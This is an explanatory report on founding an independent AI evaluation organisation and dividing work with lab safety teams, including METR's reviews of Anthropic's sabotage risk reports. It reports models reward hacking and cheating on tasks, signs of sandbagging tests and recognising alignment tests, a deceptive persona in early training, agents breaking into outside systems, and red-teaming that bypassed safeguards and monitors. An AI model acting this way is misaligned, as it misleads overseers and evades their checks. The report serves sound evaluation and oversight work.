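# Building an independent AI evaluation organisation: staffing, skills and working alongside lab safety teams

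## What an independent AI evaluator is

An independent AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests AI models or checks how the developer handles their risks. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models and publish some of the results. But they also profit from releasing the models, and much of the evidence is confidential, so customers, governments and the public often have little information beyond what the company tells them. An evaluator examines evidence the public can't see and reports on it.

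OpenAI's own safety staff tested o3, a model the company released in 2025. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had also worked with the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular). These outsiders tested early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, and then the candidates for launch. A developer can also hire a contractor, whose findings go to the developer's engineers and may never reach anyone else. So four kinds of tester might examine the same model before release, and they may even run similar tests. They differ mainly in who chose what to test and who gets to see the results.

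### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. A set of virology problems with known answers would be an evaluation. An *assessment* is broader. The glossary of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as the overall judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, and that evidence can include documents and interviews as well as test results.

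Usage isn't settled, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to cover analysis of the company as well as the model, and keeps "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Anyone signing a contract in this field should check which sense the other side means.

A score depends partly on how hard the tester tried. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools or further training. Much of the effort now goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. The score also depends on the budget, which is the number of tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) the model can use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget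 on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as performance under a given harness and budget, since it doesn't show the most the model can do.

*Red-teaming* means searching for failures by acting as an adversary. The same institute's experts red-teamed GPT-5.5 and found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that kept the pattern in place from one turn to the next.

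A *human baseline* is a measurement of how people do on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to know whether a model's score of 60% is alarming. METR's time horizon relies on these baselines. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would typically need, at which METR predicts a model will succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours, so the result depended heavily on the judgement about which successes to count.

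An *audit* checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. If a developer commits in its policy to a bioweapons test before every release, an auditor asks for the records and reports whether the tests took place. *Assurance* is the degree of confidence that the result justifies. Readers can put more trust in the claim that a model did not sabotage its tests when the person making it has read the training logs, not just the company's summary of them.

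Brundage and colleagues turn this into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of early 2026 at the first level and think the top two aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### What the tests are about

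A capability test measures whether a model *can* do something, regardless of whether it would in ordinary use. A model whose safeguards make it refuse to write attack code will score badly even if it could write it, so some testers of hacking ability work with the safeguards lowered. This makes the test more informative but also riskier. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries.

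Tests of tendency (researchers also say "propensity") examine what a model *does* when it has the choice. They are harder to interpret because a model that recognises the test can give the same answers as a well-behaved one. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by putting it in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), against 0% in the comparison samples.

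It is unclear how well such results predict behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make them informative outside the specific test settings, but he also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. OpenAI gives detailed advice on harnesses for capability and safeguard tests but explicitly leaves tests of tendency unresolved.

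Safeguard tests cover the refusals, filters and monitors around a model. Their results depend heavily on the attacker being imitated, so the tester has to decide in advance who that attacker is, what tools they have and how much money they can spend. If a tester tries only simple prompts and fails to break a filter, the result is evidence that the filter resists simple prompts and little else. Imitating an attacker with an unrealistically large budget would make the safeguards look weaker than they are in practice.

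Comparing models is another purpose, and it requires the same tasks, budgets and set of harnesses for every model, whereas a capability test requires whatever setup suits the one model best. An organisation that publishes rankings will therefore set up its tests differently from one that looks for the worst a model could do, even if both use the same tasks.

The work described so far concerns models, while a review of practices concerns the company: its security, its records, how it decides to release a model, and what it allows its own staff to run internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of models can't settle these matters, since harm can arise from a system that never reaches the public. The blogger thezvi makes a related complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four outside projects OpenAI announced in November 2026 checks whether the company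 follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems right about commitments but a little harsh on one of the four, because checking the quality of a developer's tests is already a partial review of its practices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

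### First, second and third parties

First-party work is the developer's testing of its own models. Much of the testing is still of this kind, according to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*; Google DeepMind, for example, combines automated safety evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialist teams. Second-party work is work that the developer commissions from outside for its own use. Third-party work comes from an independent organisation and serves people outside the company. (In manufacturing, the "second party" is usually a customer who inspects a supplier, so the term can mislead people who come from quality control.)

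Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is an example of the second kind. It will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment. It will publish what it learns, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work is useful because a developer needs people who will find faults while there is still time to fix them, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

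In 2025, METR, an independent organisation, did work for OpenAI that was close to second-party. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and train further. Its researchers had fine-tuned the model for harm to see whether a malicious actor could push it past the company's own danger thresholds. OpenAI wanted advice on these experiments, and METR (2025) reviewed their method. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope, and METR sent 17 to the researchers and the company's Safety Advisory Group. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that also required OpenAI to approve its public account, and it disclosed this at the top of the post.

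METR also does work that is more clearly third-party. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun receiving "employee-like access" at Anthropic, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems are called *embedded evaluators*. Third-party evaluators can also work from outside the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to examine areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking. It describes such arrangements as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods.

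The label therefore applies to each engagement. One organisation can advise a developer in the spring and publish an independent assessment of it in the autumn. It can't do first-party work, because it isn't part of the developer. However, an earlier engagement may influence a later one, so the third-party label also depends on the wider relationship between the two organisations.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. It also says the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings, keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. Accenture, a consulting firm that is an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, is an awkward choice by that standard,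 because NPR found that it also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. Whether this relationship is "significant" is a matter of judgement, but it is the kind of tie the letter addresses.

### Who does the work

By the end of 2026, AI evaluators include charities, companies and government bodies, and you can't tell much about an evaluator's service from its legal form. Apollo Research (*About Apollo*) and Goodfire (*About Us*) both describe themselves as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters oblige them to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched as a nonprofit advocating outside audits of frontier models (Fortune, 2026). It has since run its own pilot evaluation, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a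 sealed computing environment that kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the test questions confidential, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Faculty, which Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* identifies as Accenture's specialist AI business, came to evaluation from consulting.

| Organisation | Legal type | Main service |
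|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Research on measuring AI agents; published risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Research and evaluations on scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend); software for monitoring agents |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tools for overseeing AI systems; evaluations |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Interpretability: research on the internal workings of models |
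| Vals AI | Private company | Benchmarks of models on professional tasks |
| Irregular | Private company | Security research and evaluations of hacking ability |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a commercial firm | AI consulting; embedded evaluation |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Research on, and advocacy for, external audits |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Testing of frontier models and research on their risks |

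Demand for such work rose sharply in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and further admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Soon afterwards, AI safety researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was much narrower than promised.

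## How outside evaluators and lab safety teams divide the work

A developer's safety team works with a model from early training until the company retires it. An outside evaluator typically gets a few weeks with the model, or with documents about it. The internal team can fix problems it finds by changing the training or adding a safeguard, while an outsider can only recommend a fix. But an outsider has no launch date to meet, and the public has more reason to believe its findings.

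### From training to internal use

During training, the internal team can watch the model change and intervene. Anthropic's staff noticed a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and took steps against it, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic scanned its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward) for anything that would reward seeking power. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that the scan failed on 4% of them and that Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those themselves. An outsider could suggest such a scan or question its results, but only the developer can remove a bad environment from training.

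Outside evaluators can still be useful early in development, when developers can fix a problem more easily than in the week before launch. Apollo Research, for example, tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

Before release, the main job is to find out how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how internal teams do this in two stages. In the *capability assessment*, the team tests whether the model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards. In the *mitigation assessment*, the team then examines how well the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

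Third parties can contribute to either stage. The Forum says they can confirm the developer's work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In a capability assessment, a biologist might check whether the developer's questions about laboratory procedures cover the steps that are hard enough to stop people from making a weapon. In a mitigation assessment, third parties might attack the safeguards, or judge whether the evidence supports a claim that training has reduced harmful answers to an acceptable level.

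The Forum is an industry body and its report describes its member companies' practices, so it is best read as the developers' view. The report leaves nearly every choice to the developer, including when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they may investigate, and it recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary". It also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough when a model is far from the danger thresholds. This is somewhat circular, because the developer's own tests determine how far away the model is, and a developer that underestimates its model will also underestimate the need for an outside check.

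The internal team advises the people who decide whether to release a model. Outside evaluators can advise the same people, as METR did when it sent its recommendations on gpt-oss-120b to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. However, outside evaluators have no vote, and their advice may come late. METR finished reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 weeks after the model's public release.

Developers also use their models internally, sometimes before releasing them to the public. METR's *Updates* lists a January 2025 article on why testing before public release isn't an adequate way to manage the risk. The internal team monitors the AI agents that work inside the company and has daily access to their logs. Outsiders can test this monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and METR and Redwood Research later did a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises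 revealed vulnerabilities that METR described as novel.

Outside evaluators can also assess several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from agents inside those companies. An internal team would struggle to do this because its employer's rivals have little reason to share confidential evidence with it.

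### Who should build which test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a two-step way for governments to decide who should design a given test. (Who should run it is a separate question, though the two roles often overlap.) The government first asks who is capable of designing the test, then which of those candidates is most suitable, meaning quick, efficient and independent enough for the risk at stake. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the government should also ask whether it would notice if the test didn't work.

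Thurnherr and colleagues say in the memo that there are nine criteria for this, but they number only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. In the memo's worked examples, they also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is. The table applies the eight numbered criteria to three cases. Thurnherr and colleagues work through the biological case themselves, and the other two columns extend their reasoning to cases they don't discuss.

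| Criterion | Biological-weapons test using public information | Test that needs training checkpoints | Public coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare; needs biosecurity specialists | Knowledge of how training changes behaviour | Software engineering, widely available |
| Sensitive information | Probably nothing classified | Trade secrets | None |
| Urgency | High if harm could come soon | High while training continues | Usually low |
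| Incentive to prevent the harm | Developer would bear little of the damage from an attack | Developer wants to find faults but may play them down | Developers want high scores |
| Model access | Little, unless anyone can download the model | Extensive, and before release | Ordinary public access |
| Cost | Relatively low | High, if the test has to run many times | Moderate |
| Skill in the method | Studies with human participants | Fine-tuning and work on model internals | Writing tasks and scoring them reliably |
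| Ease of verification | Fair; others can review the study's design and records | Poor without the same access | Good; anyone can rerun it |

The biological case assumes an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task that could lead to misuse. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several third parties to design such studies, and possibly also require developers to design some that others can verify. They would have government bodies design in-house any test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because that test may involve classified information and needs deep access to the model. A new evaluator with biologists but no security clearances could therefore do the uplift study but should probably not take on the bioweapons test.

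The test that needs checkpoints might look for the point in training at which a model begins to hide its mistakes. The developer is the most capable designer of such a test, because it would have to be adjusted repeatedly on unreleased versions of the model. But the developer is not a very suitable designer, because nobody outside could tell whether the test worked. Thurnherr and colleagues mention letting outsiders develop tests on the company's servers. With that access, the internal team could build the test and run it throughout training, while an embedded evaluator reviews the design and reruns the test on a few checkpoints that the evaluator chooses.

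Almost anyone competent can write a coding benchmark, so the choice of who writes it can be based on independence. Developers who compete on the scores are a poor choice. They are still needed to check whether public tasks have ended up in a model's training data, which inflates its score, because only the developer can search that data thoroughly.

Thurnherr and colleagues don't weight their criteria, and they say their framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case. Reasonable people could disagree about the checkpoint test in particular, depending on whether they worry more about a conflict of interest or an incompetent test.

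### Four ways of working together

An evaluator can *run its own tests*, as METR did before the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It chooses the methods, so it can find problems that the developer's tests would miss. If the two sets of results agree, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone. The evaluator needs a version of the model close to the one people will use, and perhaps another with little safety training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this work is slow and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

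It can also *repeat the developer's tests*. Assessors seldom rerun everything and usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. Repetition can expose a bug in the original code or a score that depends on a small detail of the wording. It won't reveal that the test measures the wrong thing, because the repeated test has the same flaw.

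*Reviewing the developer's argument* takes little computing power, but the reviewer has to read many confidential documents. The reviewer follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough, looking for unstated assumptions, selective evidence, and places where the developer has treated a failure to find a problem as proof that there isn't one. The weakness of this method is that a safeguard may not work in practice the way the documents say it should.

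The remaining option is to *advise on methods*, ideally before the developer runs the tests. An adviser might ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just to solve puzzles. METR played this advisory role for gpt-oss-120b. Advice can improve the developer's tests with fewer resources than the other options require, but it can't catch mistakes in how the developer then runs them. It can also make the adviser's later verdict on the same experiment less independent.

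Evaluators often combine testing, reviewing a lab's arguments and giving advice. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mainly assesses Anthropic's argument, but it also draws on its own tests and ends with advice.

### METR's review of the pilot risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own, takes harmful actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report resembles a *safety case*, a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, and published it with an internal review and an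 external review by METR.

The report considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Three general claims that Anthropic made about Opus 4 supported the argument on every route: that it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

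METR began its official review on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft with the proposed redactions. METR also saw the unredacted text and received a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the autonomy threshold in its safety policy. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them.

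METR had completed only one of these interviews when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that one. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer models. So METR saw far more than the public did, but still had to take much of it on trust.

Anthropic's checklist answers first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. If training penalises a model for writing certain thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and a chain of thought without them is then weaker evidence of good intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

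METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was low. It "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad motives without spelling them out, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested hadn't distorted the results. Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage through some of the routes.

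An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. The drop suggests that the report improved, but it isn't a clean measure because some of the remaining issues were new. METR found the redactions justified on balance. Following METR's recommendation, Anthropic also added some information about the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and noted that it had shared its estimate of computing power with METR.

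### The review for Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. Anthropic sent METR a risk report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed the revised report too and published both reviews on 12 March. It advised readers to use the review of the February version, because that review covered the report "as originally received" (METR, 2026). Publishing both is good practice, since readers can see which criticisms disappeared and why.

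METR again saw an unredacted text, including five passages that the public version omits, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also responded to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed overall that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it recorded its view as "Uncertain" on one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

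Part of the reason was that METR and others had seen misbehaviour in their own tests. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, against five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR cautions that the comparison is rough because it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. None of the misbehaviour was severe, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some of it, so METR thought the assessment might have missed other problems too. METR also thought models could recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests.

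METR's other major disagreement was about the limits of what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff, in which none of 16 participants believed that better tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally thought otherwise. Three had considered it likely and two already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up. METR couldn't tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them. It recommended tests that could set a more rigorous upper limit on the model's abilities.

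This seems to me the kind of point that an outside reviewer is well placed to make.

Anthropic had already published the original answers in its system card (a developer's public document about a new model), and someone with no stake in the conclusion compared them with the summary.

After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and another that private correspondence had already partly resolved, but the two major disagreements remained. One of the two significant issues it removed was that Anthropic had considered mainly reinforcement learning as a source of misaligned goals, when other phases of training could also produce them.

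Anthropic's private answers didn't always reassure METR. Anthropic said that one set of experiments, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model had probably performed worse on these tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

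METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. The same review before launch would therefore have given weaker assurance, which is a problem if such reviews are meant to inform release decisions. Many of METR's recommendations were things only Anthropic could do, such as expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%.

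METR criticised this style of evidence again in May, when it reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the risks of AI that automates research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

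### Three objections to using outsiders

Insiders know more than outside evaluators, which is partly why *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) gives developers the primary responsibility for evaluation, though it accepts that there are good reasons for third parties to test models too. One objection to outside evaluation is that it just duplicates insiders' work, and duplication can waste effort. During the pilot review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset of agent behaviour, but dropped the idea after Anthropic's researchers helped it see that the dataset didn't match what the monitors were looking for.

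The correction about the chain of thought is the best reply. Anthropic had the relevant information all along, but its first answer was wrong, and it discovered the error because METR asked for details. This shows that an evaluator can be useful while knowing less than the people it questions. It doesn't prove that only an outsider would have asked, since another internal team could have done so. An evaluator with a small staff should probably spend its time on the assumptions the developer finds convenient, and rerun routine tests only when a result is close to a threshold.

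A more serious objection is that outsiders lend a company credibility without providing oversight. METR said something similar about its early work, stating that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and describing those projects as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect deployment. Its access was also inadequate. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities METR was testing.

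The later reviews are better in that METR published its disagreements, some of them about central claims. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a field in which frontier companies still largely control what is assessed, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. METR disclosed this power and wants to remove it from future agreements.

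So the objection was right about METR's early work and is still partly right about the reviews. The reviews are informed second opinions, and METR had no power to delay a release. An evaluator can at least avoid overstating its role. Its report should state who chose the scope, what access it lacked, and whether the work could have affected the decision to deploy.

The last objection is that developers will use outsiders as an excuse to cut their own safety teams. The Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. But it also says that one benefit of outside specialists is that developers needn't maintain "large standing teams across every possible risk domain". This is sensible for rare expertise, since a company may need a particular kind of virologist for only a few weeks a year. It would be dangerous to apply the same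 reasoning to the people who monitor a company's agents or build its safeguards.

METR's reviews suggest that outsiders can't replace a lab's internal safety staff. Someone at Anthropic had to answer the questions, investigate the training pressure, check the environments that the scan had missed and rewrite the report. With a weaker internal team, METR would have had less evidence to review and nobody to act on its advice. A company that mainly wants to save money may still try to replace its own staff with outsiders. An evaluator that supplies staff or expertise should therefore ask who will do the work when the contract ends, and be wary if the company plans to just hire it again.

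## Choosing what to offer and getting through the first year

### The first decisions

A new evaluator has to choose a risk to cover, and the best choice depends partly on what the founders already know. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started what became METR, which first tested whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself across the internet. She told TIME in 2024 that testing for these abilities took less specialised expertise than testing for biological weapons, and that METR was particularly worried about AI that could act fully independently, since nobody could simply turn it off. Engineers who start with virology would have to hire a virologist before they could judge whether their test questions were good.

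Apollo Research started in 2023, when Barnes's group was still ARC Evals. In its founding post, it described ARC's approach as "broad and less deep" and its own as "narrow and deep". Its initial focus would be deception, which it would study from the start with prompts, further training and work on model internals. It added that a second team would be worth having even without these differences, because several somewhat uncorrelated teams are better than one. That argument may persuade a funder, but it is less likely to win a first customer, who could just as easily go to the older team.

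As of late 2026, METR covers autonomy, Apollo covers scheming and Irregular covers hacking, so a new team would probably do better to look elsewhere. It could test AI systems in use, such as a bank's customer assistant, whose behaviour depends on the bank's instructions and data as well as on the model. The team would mainly need permission from the bank, which may be easier to persuade than an AI developer. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* stresses that such tests must represent the system's purpose and reflect real user interactions. Testing in less widely covered languages may be another opportunity. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that an international network of government AI institutes agrees that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently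 across them.

The next decision is what to sell and what to give away. The UK institute gave away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports that other governments and some leading developers use it. Apollo published papers and a starter guide, while the UK institute paid Apollo to build tests for deceptive abilities. A small team could likewise give away software and methods to attract users, and charge for its staff's time.

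An evaluation organisation should keep many of its test questions private, because published questions may end up in a model's training data. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, describes keeping private test sets as a good role for impartial third parties. According to the post, developers can also use published questions to generate more training data, so an evaluator has to withhold a large proportion of its questions to reduce the risk substantially.

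Founders should then ask who will use the result, and the answer may change their earlier choices. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network of institutes' guide for third-party evaluators, gives the example of a hiring tool. One employer mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones. The same tool could suit the first employer but not the second, so an evaluator needs to know which employer will read the report before deciding what to measure.

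Much of this work can start with public models. Apollo said in its founding post that its research could be useful even if no developer ever let it audit a state-of-the-art model. Its first prominent result, demonstrated for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, was that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, train it further and examine its internals without asking permission. But public models reveal little about a developer's unreleased checkpoints or internal practices. Apollo also expected sufficiently capable models to fool every test that measures only behaviour, so it planned to seek deeper access eventually.

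### How four evaluators began

Barnes had spent three years at OpenAI, where she considered herself one of the most openly critical employees. She thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations and that she would be more effective outside the company. She started alone within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and the group became independent as METR in December 2023. By March 2024 it had 20 employees.

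Apollo's founding post listed a team of eight, one of whom would join a few months later. Apollo had enough money to start, but estimated a funding gap of $1.4 million for the first year and said it could effectively use another $7–10 million. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering funds on Apollo's behalf. In its first-year review, Apollo Research (2024) reported money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months.

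The UK institute began with government backing and, by its own account, "no playbook". It evaluated 16 models in its first year. *Third-Party Evals* (Pour, 2024) describes the first year of Harmony Intelligence, a public benefit company that Pour co-founded and that worked only on catastrophic risks.

| | ARC Evals, later METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Safety Institute | Harmony Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
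| Starting team | Barnes alone | Eight people | A new government body | Four research engineers by the end of the first year |
| First money | Support through ARC | Starter funding, with a $1.4M gap | UK government | Pour doesn't say |
| First product | Tests for self-replication | Public demonstration of deception | Sets of tests for several risks; Inspect | Two papers, on automated red-teaming and a database of AI risks; tests for partners |
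| First partners | OpenAI and Anthropic | UK institute and OpenAI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Two leading labs, a government and a research funder |
| What went wrong | Tests weren't ready; access to GPT-4 was poor | Projects too large; little outside feedback; slow fundraising | Admits no specific mistakes; calls evaluation "a new science" | Names no mistakes of its own; complains that testing is voluntary and its science weak |

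The table is thin evidence about what makes an evaluator succeed, because all four organisations survived their first year and the last three columns rely on what they chose to disclose. Still, METR and Apollo both started inside another organisation, and the UK institute had government funding. A host can handle some of the administration while the founders find out whether anyone wants their work.

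METR broadened its interest in self-replication into measuring how well models work on their own, and it now reviews developers' risk reports too. Apollo has become a public benefit corporation and sells software as well as researching scheming. The UK institute has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, still tests frontier models, and coordinates the international network in 2026. Harmony wasn't among the four evaluators that OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments in November 2026.

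### Which early lessons still hold

Apollo's biggest mistake was probably taking on projects that were too large. It tried to invent a new framework and technique for interpreting models in about nine months. The parts were hard to check separately, so the team waited a long time to learn whether any of it worked. The team also moved to large models before it was sure of the results on toy ones, and the findings were mostly negative. In another project, Apollo set out to show from beginning to end how outcome-based training could make a model deceptive, but later cut the project to a small part of the original question. Apollo still believes in ambitious projects but planned to shrink them sooner when they prove too hard.

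In 2026, a test that takes nine months to build may measure something that every new model can do by the time it is ready. A founder can limit the wasted work by making each part useful on its own, for example by publishing the questions and human baseline for one task before starting on the next.

Apollo also kept its interpretability research private for six months because it feared that publication would help others build more capable models. It lost more outside feedback than it had expected, though it remained unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time. An evaluator in 2026 has better reasons for secrecy, since its tests may contain attack instructions or questions that models shouldn't see in training. But it can still show the design of its tests to a few trusted reviewers. ISED recommends giving the public, trusted institutions and developers different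 amounts of detail, which would have been a reasonable compromise for Apollo too.

For its first nine months, Apollo consulted experts only informally. It then appointed three official advisers, met them regularly, and soon noticed the benefits. Appointing advisers early is easy, and there is little reason to think this lesson is out of date. Apollo's fundraising problems are harder to avoid. Its leaders spent much more time raising money than they had planned, and it lost candidates to industry because it couldn't make firm offers quickly or match salaries. New demand for evaluators may make fundraising easier, but it also gives good candidates more places to work.

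Harmony's lessons are about choosing and checking tests. Pour complained that many evaluations produce a worrying score that everyone then agrees doesn't show anything important. His team tried to measure things that would change people's minds, such as a large shift in what attackers can do to computer systems. It also spent a lot of time with partners checking that each test measured what it claimed to, and Pour gave human baselines as one way to do this. Both lessons still hold in 2026, and the first is a good reason not to start projects whose results wouldn't change anyone's mind.

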